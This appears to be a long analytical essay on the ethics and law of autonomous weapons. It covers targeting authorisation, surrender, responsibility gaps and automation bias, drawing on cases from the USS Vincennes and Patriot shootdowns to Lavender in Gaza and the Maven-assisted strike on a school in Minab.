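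Baker, in *Autonomous Weapons and the Epistemology of Targeting*, replies that armed forces have long used weapons without knowing exactly what or whom they will hit. A helicopter crew that picks up a fleeting sonar contact may drop a Mk 46 homing torpedo, in service since the early 1960s. If it hits a different enemy submarine from the one the crew detected, Baker says "so be it!", because the crew meant it to hit any submarine within range. When a radar traces incoming shells back to the enemy's guns, the gunners who fire back intend to kill everyone serving those guns, without knowing who is there. Baker concludes that the real dispute is about how much a person must know before killing, and that critics cannot demand more knowledge for autonomous weapons than for weapons already in use.

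Baker is right that a general intention is still an intention, but his examples support less than he wants because both begin with evidence of a particular enemy, either a sonar contact or the track of a shell. A commander who releases the two-hour weapon against the column has such evidence, but one who sends it across a valley in case there are tanks may not.

### Four ways to destroy a tank

Suppose an officer has good reason to expect enemy tanks on a forest road tonight. The officer could shell the grid square that the road crosses, mine the road, send a patrol with anti-tank rockets and orders to attack any enemy tank, or release an autonomous weapon. Suppose also that each method would destroy the same tank, kill its crew and harm nobody else. The officer does not know which tank it will be, whichever method is used.

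| Act | What the officer settles beforehand | What sets off the strike | How the officer can call it off | Who sees the tank and can hold fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelling a grid square | A place and a time | The order to fire | By stopping the guns | Nobody |
| Laying mines | A place and a trigger | The tank's weight | By clearing the mines | Nobody |
| Sending a patrol | A task, a place and rules | A soldier's decision | By radio, if it works | The patrol |
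| Releasing an autonomous weapon | An area, a period and a target profile | A match with the profile | By a link, if there is one | Nobody, unless someone is watching |

For a fair comparison, the four acts must carry equal risks as well as produce equal results, because the officer may have been lucky. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, starts from the traditional view that knowledge is justified true belief. A soldier might correctly take someone for a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating them. But the charity also treats fighters, so the belief is true by luck. Similarly, an officer who mines a road that school buses use has acted recklessly even if only a tank ever drives over the mines. We can therefore assume that in each case the officer had equally good grounds for thinking that only enemy tanks would use the road that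 night.

On that assumption, knowing which tank the weapon will hit adds little. A sniper rarely knows the target's name, and learning it would not make the shot more justified. The facts that matter are whether the tank belongs to the enemy, whether its crew is still fighting and who else is nearby. An officer who picks out a tank on a drone's video usually learns these facts in the process. That is a good practical reason to prefer specific authorisation, but the benefit comes from the facts, which could sometimes come from another source.

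The difference in intention is harder to dismiss. Outside war, a general intention is enough for guilt. Someone who leaves a poisoned flask in a staff room to kill whoever drinks from it cannot plead that he had nobody in particular in mind. But a justified killing needs a reason that holds for each person killed. The officer can give one for the crew on the forest road, because they were driving a tank towards the officer's own troops. A soldier who had aimed at that tank would give the same reason. If the crew has given up, the reason no longer holds, although the tank still fits the profile. The ICRC's worry about missing reasons is therefore justified when the target fits the profile but the reason no longer holds. It does not count against a strike where the reason still holds.

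Whether an officer can reconsider an authorisation has little to do with whether it was general or specific. An officer may be able to recall a patrol with very general orders but not a missile fired at one chosen building. If nothing changed on the road before the strike, the chance to call it off made no difference to the crew, but it was still worth having because something could have changed.

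On this point an autonomous weapon might even do better than a shell or a mine. Devitt observes that for most of the history of long-range weapons, people have accepted the harm done when circumstances change after launch as terrible but not immoral, if those who fired did their best with what they knew. If a child walks into the building while a shell is in the air, nobody can stop it. A weapon that could notice the child and abort the attack would be an improvement, even though no person would make that decision.

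### What a subordinate adds

Officers routinely send out patrols without knowing whom the patrols will kill, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the order defective. The authoriser's ignorance of the target therefore cannot by itself make it wrong to release an autonomous weapon. With a patrol, however, another person will see the target before attacking it.

That person may find a reason to hold fire that the officer never considered. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre about his time in a sniper team in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled the team while reporting its position to the Taliban by radio. The snipers did not target her. Scharre thinks that a weapon programmed to kill might have attacked her, and that the attack might have been legal.

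A human subordinate can also act on the purpose behind an order. Schieman points out in *The Soldier's Share* that when communications fail, commanders expect soldiers to work out from the situation what the commander would want. He adds that it would be quite wrong to place the same trust in a weapon like the submarine-hunting CAPTOR mine. If the officer wanted the tanks stopped to protect a bridge, and the bridge has since collapsed, the patrol may see that an attack is now pointless. The autonomous weapon will attack anyway unless its designers anticipated that situation.

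The possibility of refusal restrains the officer as well. An officer who wants prisoners shot must find soldiers willing to shoot them, and some may refuse or report the order. An officer with a suitable machine doesn't need anyone's agreement. But people who are free to refuse an order are also free to exceed it, and some commit crimes that nobody ordered.

A subordinate who cannot see the target is a much weaker safeguard. The gun crew shelling the grid square can refuse to fire, but usually knows no more about the road than the officer does. Sending a patrol that fires at anything that moves would also add little. An operator who watches an autonomous weapon's video and has time to stop the weapon could be a better safeguard than such a patrol.

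The patrol fired that night, so the tank crew gained nothing from the fact that a soldier could have spared them. Those who think a target is owed a human decision will say that the crew at least received one. For everyone else, having a subordinate there is valuable mainly when the road is not as the officer expected.

### Twenty tanks and two hundred other vehicles

An invented example shows how much a change on the ground can matter. Suppose the armoured column has spread out across a valley that now holds 20 enemy tanks and 200 civilian vehicles. The commander's weapon strikes 95 per cent of the tanks it examines and 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles. Assume that it examines each vehicle once, has enough munitions to strike everything it classifies as a tank, and performs as well in the valley as it did in testing.

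The commander should then expect 0.95 × 20 = 19 strikes on tanks and 0.01 × 200 = 2 on civilian vehicles, so 2 strikes in 21 would be wrong. Now suppose that 15 tanks leave before the weapon begins its search, while the civilian traffic stays the same:

| Tanks in the valley | Expected strikes on tanks | Expected strikes on civilian vehicles | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 2 | 9.5% |
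| 5 | 4.75 | 2 | About 30% |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 100% |

The weapon's accuracy, the order and the expected harm to civilians are all unchanged, but the attack now achieves far less, and its justification depended on what it would achieve. Suppose the commander had judged that destroying the tanks justified striking at most one civilian vehicle for every five tanks struck. With 20 tanks in the valley, the weapon would strike more than nine for each civilian vehicle, and with 5 it would strike fewer than two and a half. The attack exceeds the commander's limit once fewer than 11 tanks remain, even though nobody has made a new decision.

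The ICRC would not allow even the attack on 20 tanks. It regards releasing such a weapon as an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. Here, if mistakes are independent, there is an 87 per cent chance that the weapon will strike at least one civilian vehicle.

Much also depends on the assumption that the weapon examines each vehicle only once. If it circled the valley and examined every vehicle ten times, with an independent 1 per cent chance of error each time, it would strike about 19 civilian vehicles along with all 20 tanks. The true figure would probably be lower, because real errors tend to cluster on the same vehicles. Even so, a commander who knows only the 1 per cent error rate does not know enough to launch.

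The same arithmetic applies to people. A pilot with the same error rates would hit the same share of wrong vehicles, but might turn back after noticing that most of the tanks had gone. Designers could give the weapon a crude version of that ability, for example by making it stop if it finds far fewer tanks than the commander expected.

Without such a safeguard, the commander has to gamble. Suppose there is an even chance at launch that the 15 tanks will leave. On average the weapon would strike about 12 tanks and 2 civilian vehicles, which is within the commander's limit. Yet half the time it would carry out an attack that the commander would have refused with up-to-date information. The gamble might be justified if waiting would let the tanks overrun a town, but not if the commander could have looked again. Ignorance of the target matters here even though the commander was conscientious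 and calculated correctly.

### Crews who surrender

Tanks are fairly easy to count, but planning for surrender is much harder, partly because the attack itself makes surrender more likely. Once two tanks in a column are burning, the other crews have a strong reason to climb out and surrender. The commander assumed at launch that every crew would be fighting, and each successful strike makes that assumption less reliable.

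The law does not specify one standard sign of surrender that designers could build a weapon to recognise. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of intention to surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a sign of intention to negotiate. It adds that a soldier putting down a rifle may look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it, and that a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds. A weapon could hold fire whenever it detected people standing beside a tank, which would spare many crews, but the enemy would soon learn to protect its tanks by posting someone beside each one.

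Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, people are *hors de combat* if they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Nathan Wood was fairly optimistic about machines recognising raised hands, but he and fellow philosopher Steven Umbrello have also written about a harder problem. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* argues that whether someone is in the enemy's power depends on what each side can do to the other.

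Umbrello and Wood imagine tanks in the 1991 Gulf War meeting a platoon of Iraqi soldiers in open desert. The Iraqis have rifles, which cannot hurt a tank, and no apparent means of calling for help. Umbrello and Wood think the Iraqis are arguably out of the fight, though they are armed, healthy and showing no sign of surrender. If the tanks are escorting infantry, however, the Iraqis can kill some of the infantry, so they remain lawful targets. The same reasoning would protect an isolated enemy company from an autonomous drone flying alone, but not from a drone supporting commandos on the ground.

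If this is right, an authorisation can lapse without any change in the target. Once the commandos leave, the enemy company becomes protected, but a target profile that describes only the enemy could not capture the difference. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no fixed standard will work, even for one type of weapon, and that commanders must be able to change the targeting rules during an operation. In a battle for a city, for example, the right rule might change from day to day as districts change hands.

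They acknowledge that their reading of the law is controversial. It seems to protect soldiers on a supply train far from the front, whom armies may lawfully attack, and they admit they have no direct answer to this objection. But their conclusion about commanders does not depend on this wider reading. The possibility of ordinary surrender is enough to show that a weapon should either be able to receive new instructions or have so little time to search that crews are unlikely to surrender before it finishes.

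A commander who plans a two-hour search can foresee that some crews may surrender, and has chosen a weapon that might not detect a surrender. This weakens a possible defence of the weapon, that artillery kills surrendering soldiers too and nobody blames gunners who could not have known.

Umbrello and Wood point out that attackers must spare anyone they should recognise as *hors de combat*, but commit a war crime under Protocol I only if they know that the person is *hors de combat*. A commander fifty miles away normally does not know this, so a weapon could kill one surrendering crew after another without anyone being guilty of that crime.

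### Who answers for the strike

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, built a general argument on a case of this kind. He imagined an aircraft under the control of advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned or misread the scene. It has its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too costly or that the killing would frighten other enemy troops. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow considered whom they could charge instead:

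- The designers made a system that would form its own aims and learn from experience, so it would be unfair to blame them for a decision that they neither made nor could predict.
- The commanding officer sent the machine into battle but did not control what it decided there. In a passage that Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes, Sparrow objects to holding officers "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control".
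- The machine made the decision, but since nobody can punish a machine, holding it responsible would mean nothing.

This leaves a responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. He regards this as the least that soldiers owe an enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the death and why. He accepts that some accidental deaths are nobody's fault, but he rejects weapons that typically cause such deaths. He has a similar objection to anti-personnel mines, because nobody who uses them takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

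Sparrow's argument does not apply to every autonomous weapon. He had in mind machines with something like beliefs and values of their own, which could have reasons for bombing prisoners. A weapon that matches the shape and heat of a tank has no such reasons, and Sparrow thought that "fire and forget" weapons raised no new ethical question. Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects the responsibility gap altogether, because he does not accept that a machine could really decide without being responsible.

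The valley example also shows that people can be responsible for harm without knowing whom it will affect. The commander who released the weapon among 200 civilian vehicles expected it to strike two of them. The commander could not have said which two, but is still answerable for both because he or she accepted that loss in deciding to launch. Sparrow's objection is stronger when the harm is of a kind nobody expected.

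Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, and propose that a person of high standing could volunteer. The volunteer would accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines did, even if their only connection to the harm was this earlier promise. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that the volunteer would receive the prestige of a high office in return.

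Agreeing in advance to take the blame removes some of the unfairness that troubled Sparrow, much as a loan guarantor cannot complain about having to repay the loan. But a guarantor owes money without having done anything wrong, whereas blame for a killing normally depends on what a person did or failed to do. The volunteer also could not tell the relatives why the soldier died. The promise is more useful if the volunteer can refuse to deploy the weapon, because the prospect of blame then gives them a reason to be careful.

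There may also be no suitable volunteers. *A Moral Bind?* discusses a similar proposal from Taddeo and Blanchard, and cites recent research on the incentives people face within armed forces as a reason to doubt that it is feasible.

Schieman thinks the existing idea of command responsibility is enough. Soldiers in war act for a political community and under commanders, so they and their commanders share responsibility for what they do. His main example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq who took part with other soldiers in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and shot her parents and six-year-old sister. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and had written on a screening form that he had no interests apart from killing Iraqis. Schieman blames Green fully, but also blames the leaders who kept him on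 duty.

The law supports this to some extent. After the Second World War, the Allies executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. The principle that commanders answer for what they should have known is named after him. Schieman applies it to weapons, arguing that a navy that laid CAPTOR mines knew they must have some error rate and was therefore responsible for keeping them away from merchant ships. He recommends trusting sophisticated weapons with less than they appear able to do, as societies do with teenagers. He accepts that this may place an unfairly heavy burden on commanders.

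The comparison with Green covers only careless commanders. If Green's leaders had screened him properly and he had hidden his intentions, he alone would have been to blame. If a commander tests a weapon properly and sets sensible limits, but it still bombs a surrendering column, there is no equivalent of Green to blame. The commander can explain the decision and owes the dead an investigation, but may not deserve blame. Some gap in responsibility remains, though it is much narrower than the one Sparrow described. Such strikes resemble the accidents he was willing to accept if they are rare, but a commander who keeps using the weapon when they are common is no longer careful.

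*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and denies that the technology creates any gap. It attributes any loss of accountability to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. This is plausible when a force has failed to keep records or to say who approved a weapon, but less so when the commander has been careful, since even good records might show that nobody did anything wrong.

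In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders take responsibility in advance by signing an "advance control directive". This is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the medical treatment they want if they become unable to decide. The commander's directive would describe the weapon, the conditions it is fit for, the missions and risks the commander accepts, and who is responsible for what. Before signing, the commander would rehearse the operation in simulations that slow down very fast engagements and speed up very slow ones so that a person can follow them.

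For Devitt, a commander's signature makes them responsible only if they are free to refuse, understand the likely consequences and are capable of making the decision. An officer's approval means little if they have seen only favourable test results, much as a patient's consent means little if the doctor has hidden the risks. This answers part of Sparrow's complaint, because blaming an officer who met these conditions would be much less unfair than blaming one who did not.

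Advance care planning began in the 1970s, but Devitt concedes that there is a wealth of evidence that directives have failed to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few people can think through enough possibilities beforehand. Devitt hopes that weapons will be easier to plan for because commanders can restrict what they do. But a doctor or relative can interpret a patient's directive in light of events, whereas the weapon will not be "capable of changing its mind about the agreement" or departing from it. Grounded Curiosity's article *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control while the weapon is in use.

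A directive would be most useful if it stated when the authorisation ends. The commander in the valley could write that the weapon must stop if there are fewer than 11 tanks, and engineers could try to build that limit into it. To write the rule, the commander would have to work out why 20 tanks justified the attack and 5 would not. An equally clear rule for surrender would be much harder to write, and a commander who could not write one would have good reason to keep a person watching or to choose another weapon.

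## Whether people who approve each target really judge

Keeping a person in charge of each strike is a safeguard only if that person judges the target. Official inquiries, experiments and reports from recent wars show several ways someone can approve a target without judging it.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), is unusually precise because the ship's Aegis system recorded what its radar detected and which buttons the operators pressed. Investigators could compare what the consoles displayed with what the crew reported.

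The recordings show the airliner climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. Early in the flight, an operator also picked up a code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. That code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since the airliner had taken off from an airport that the Iranian air force also used and the operator had not adjusted the equipment to follow the airliner. The operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the identification.

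Less than a minute before the captain fired, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, when it was still climbing. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, but his air defence adviser had a smaller console directly in front of him that could. The adviser passed on the report without checking it, and later told investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them."

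Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before that decision, and General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. His ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, with one of its two guns out of action.

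Crist thought the false report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was flying straight at the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe found no culpable conduct on board, though he was judging his own service. His recommendations included a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

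The inquiry does not support the claim by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew overruled it. They present the case as algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement. Crowe stressed that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that decision to people. The crew had accurate data on height, speed and course, but under stress they saw the attack they were expecting.

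### The Patriot batteries

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot system had misidentified both aircraft, and people accepted its mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

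The crews had few ways to check these classifications. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links to other radars and headquarters were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Board's public summary does not give the time the crews had before the two shots, but it describes the operating procedure as largely automatic and reports that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied.

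That training did not suit this war. Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false targets in addition to the nine real ones. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts the two shootdowns at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which matches two out of eleven.

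The Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the crews almost certainly hit all nine missiles. It recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Crowe had also wanted better displays after the Vincennes, but to help its crew read accurate data. The Patriot crews needed a way to discover that the machine was wrong.

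### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

Accidents show that people can misuse a machine's output but not how often they do. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this on about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which they had ten or seven seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, they received advice after answering and could change their answer. The advice came at random from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the instructions described as extensively tested or still in testing. Whether the advice was right was also random.

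People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing may be wise to accept advice, so changing an answer is not necessarily a sign of bias.

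Kahn and Horowitz, joined by Samotin, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
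| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, even after adjustment for their practice scores and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the public gained experience with AI in that time.

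The last row probably overstates distrust of AI. The study counts 516 rounds for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). The 516 therefore seem to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and the AI agreed. The cadets had no reason to change their answers in those rounds, but the study would have counted them as rejecting good advice.

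For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 Australian trainee officers in 2024. Each trainee acted as a gunner protecting colleagues and watched twelve video clips in which a stranger carried a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone. Each clip had a correct label, a wrong label or no label on the screen. The labels, which were of the kind AI software might produce, had no significant effect on whether the trainees fired correctly, even when the researchers blurred the footage.

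The trainees' own judgement was sometimes poor. The researchers estimated that when a man in military clothing was wrongly labelled, the trainees made the right decision 94 per cent of the time if he carried a rifle, but 32 per cent of the time if he carried an oddly shaped camera. Most would have shot the man with the camera. A correct label made no difference, and the trainees remained confident even when they were wrong.

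Other participants have deferred far more. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which people identified targets in simulated strikes and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. In both, the advice cut their accuracy by about 20 per cent. They were more willing to change an identification from enemy to civilian than from civilian to enemy, so bad advice may be more likely to make people hold fire than kill.

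The largest study of military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israelis on a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, they tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike might harm many civilians. They distrusted it less, and weighed its recommendations more carefully, when its recommendations came with explanations.

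These results count against the idea that soldiers automatically obey machines. But volunteers who know researchers are watching have good reason to be careful, and none of these experiments reproduces a night shift with hundreds of targets to approve and a commander asking for more.

### Target lists in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that after the Hamas attacks of October 2023 the army relied heavily on Lavender, a decision-support system that rated how likely individual Palestinians were to be militants. It marked up to 37,000 people as likely militants. A second system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets.

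One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew that about one in ten of the people Lavender marked had little or no connection to militant groups. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. Checking the target's sex could catch almost none of these mistakes, because a teacher with the same name as a fighter may also be a man.

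The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definitions. Outsiders cannot test either account without the army's records. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in The Washington Post, think the claim that officers had only seconds to approve each target was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

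If so, the most important judgement was the choice of that level. A commander who decides that a 90 per cent chance of being a militant is enough has made a decision about a class of people. An officer who then approves the names above that level formally gives specific authorisation, but adds little unless he or she looks at evidence that the software did not use. The real decision resembles a deployment authorisation, even though every victim is named on a list.

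The lack of time was also partly a choice. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could spend an hour on each of 37,000 names in 37 days. An army that wanted the strikes sooner would have to employ more analysts, approve fewer targets or check them less carefully.

### Maven and the school at Minab

Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite pictures, sensor data and intelligence reports to help staff find and process targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps used it to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Newsweek (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the 2026 US-Israeli war on Iran. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds, though many teams worked at once and staff had presumably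 prepared some targets beforehand.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing at least 123 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in total and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The Pentagon has investigated, but Newsweek reported that it had not released its findings by 26 November. Most of what is publicly known comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg and other American media. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarises it in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The United States had classified the site as military years earlier. By 2018 commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that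 was not connected to the main military database.

Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag intelligence that was out of date or inconsistent. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. Each side could assume the other was checking. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, adds that staff cuts contributed and that the Pentagon had gutted its office for protecting civilians.

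On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also said a human makes the final decision, but said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

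If Petraeus is right, the strike met the formal requirement of specific authorisation. Human approval also ought to work best in this kind of attack, because a building does not move and planners can study it for months. Nobody has published how long the final reviewer spent on the school, but more time would have helped only if it had led that person to the satellite pictures or the 2019 note. Two reviewers who each miss one bad target in ten will both miss about one in a hundred if they use separate evidence, but the second review adds nothing if both read the same outdated entry.

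Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could work well if the software compares each target with recent pictures, but the mistake could happen again if staff assume the software has done their checking for them. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility for the strike.

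### Weapons that selected people themselves

There is much less evidence about weapons that strike people nobody has approved as targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes two cases from Ukraine in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion piece calling for a treaty.

In 2024 a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and that "we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. This may have been the first time that autonomous drones killed people, but the account of how they chose their victims comes from a manufacturer. His account does not cover whether the drones could have recognised a wounded man or someone trying to surrender. If the drones kill everyone in the area, people who should not be attacked are protected only by the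 commander's knowledge of who is there.

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Forensic analysis showed that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that the operators selected a category of target and no particular victim. They did not select a particular victim, but the drone does not seem to have mistaken the civilians for propane tanks. It crashed on the way, as remotely piloted drones sometimes do. An operator with a working video link might have steered it over the building or into an empty street, so the case supports keeping a link more clearly than requiring approval of each target.

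Neither case shows whether autonomous weapons make more mistakes than people do. Comparing them would require knowing how many autonomous weapons armies have launched and what each one hit, and the same figures for attacks that people approved in similar places. The Minab strike killed about fifty times as many people as the Zaporizhzhia drone, but that is because of the size of the weapons and the number of people inside the school.

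### People who held back

Approval would mean little if people never refused it. In the best-known refusal, an officer rejected a missile warning rather than a proposed strike. Sharma's *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* retells the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a satellite warning system reported American missiles on their way. Petrov correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. It had reported only five missiles, too few for a real first strike, and ground radar had detected nothing.

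Some people also held back on the day of the Vincennes disaster. Rogers had permission to fire when the airliner came within 20 miles if it ignored his warnings, which it did. He waited because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals he expected from a fighter. Another American warship, the USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles to the east. Its crew judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*.

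Petrov and Rogers each had a piece of evidence that did not fit the alarm, and each was free to act on it. Rogers lost that freedom, or thought he had, as the aircraft came closer and he received the false report that it was descending. These stories come from a biased sample, since people remember the officer who rightly ignored a warning and seldom hear of one who wrongly did. They show that human judgement can stop a disaster, but they are little evidence of how often it does.

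### When approval is a judgement

How much time a person needs depends on the decision. A few seconds may be enough to confirm that a fast object coming straight at a ship is a missile, but not to work out whether a name on a list belongs to a fighter. Having time also doesn't help if the person lacks the evidence. At Minab, for example, the analysts' note was in the wrong database for about seven years.

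The person approving a target therefore needs some way to tell when the machine is wrong. Rogers's adviser had the altitude on his console. The Patriot crews would have needed a reliable way to recognise friendly aircraft, and the staff at Central Command would have needed a recent photograph. An explanation from the software can help, as *Black Box Warfare* suggests, but one based on the same faulty data may only make a mistake more convincing.

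Workload matters partly because reliable machines are hard to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 200 correct targets in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Airports have a similar problem with baggage screeners, and address it by adding images of fake weapons to the X-ray scans. An army could insert known errors into its target lists in training and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch almost none, their approval is a formality, even if they feel they are being careful.

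If 10 of 100 proposed targets are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything leaves all 10 on the list. A reviewer who catches half of the errors but also rejects a tenth of the good targets approves 81 good ones and 5 wrong ones. This lowers the share of wrong targets among those approved from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent, but it also removes 9 legitimate targets. If a commander treats those 9 rejections as failures, the reviewers will soon approve everything.

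Whether people are free to refuse a target depends on what happens to those who do. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that an organisation can treat judgement either as an obligation or as friction to be minimised. When an organisation prizes speed and volume, AI narrows a commander's options before the commander realises there was a choice. Someone shown three buildings as proposed targets can reject a bad one, but cannot easily ask about an option the software never displayed, such as waiting a day.

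A person may have all these things and still judge badly. In Afghanistan, Ramos had several sources and the freedom to hold fire, and his platoon still shot the wrong people. But he did make a judgement, and investigators could ask what he had believed and why. An officer who approved a name after checking only that it belonged to a man could say little about why that person should be killed.

### Better oversight or more delegation

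Supporters of human control and supporters of autonomous weapons can both cite these failures. After studying operators who trusted a machine too much, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Someone reading the Vincennes inquiry could as easily conclude that the crew should have had less control. A simple rule against firing at an aircraft that is climbing and transmitting a civilian code would have saved the airliner. It might also have let through an attacker imitating an airliner, a danger that Crowe raised.

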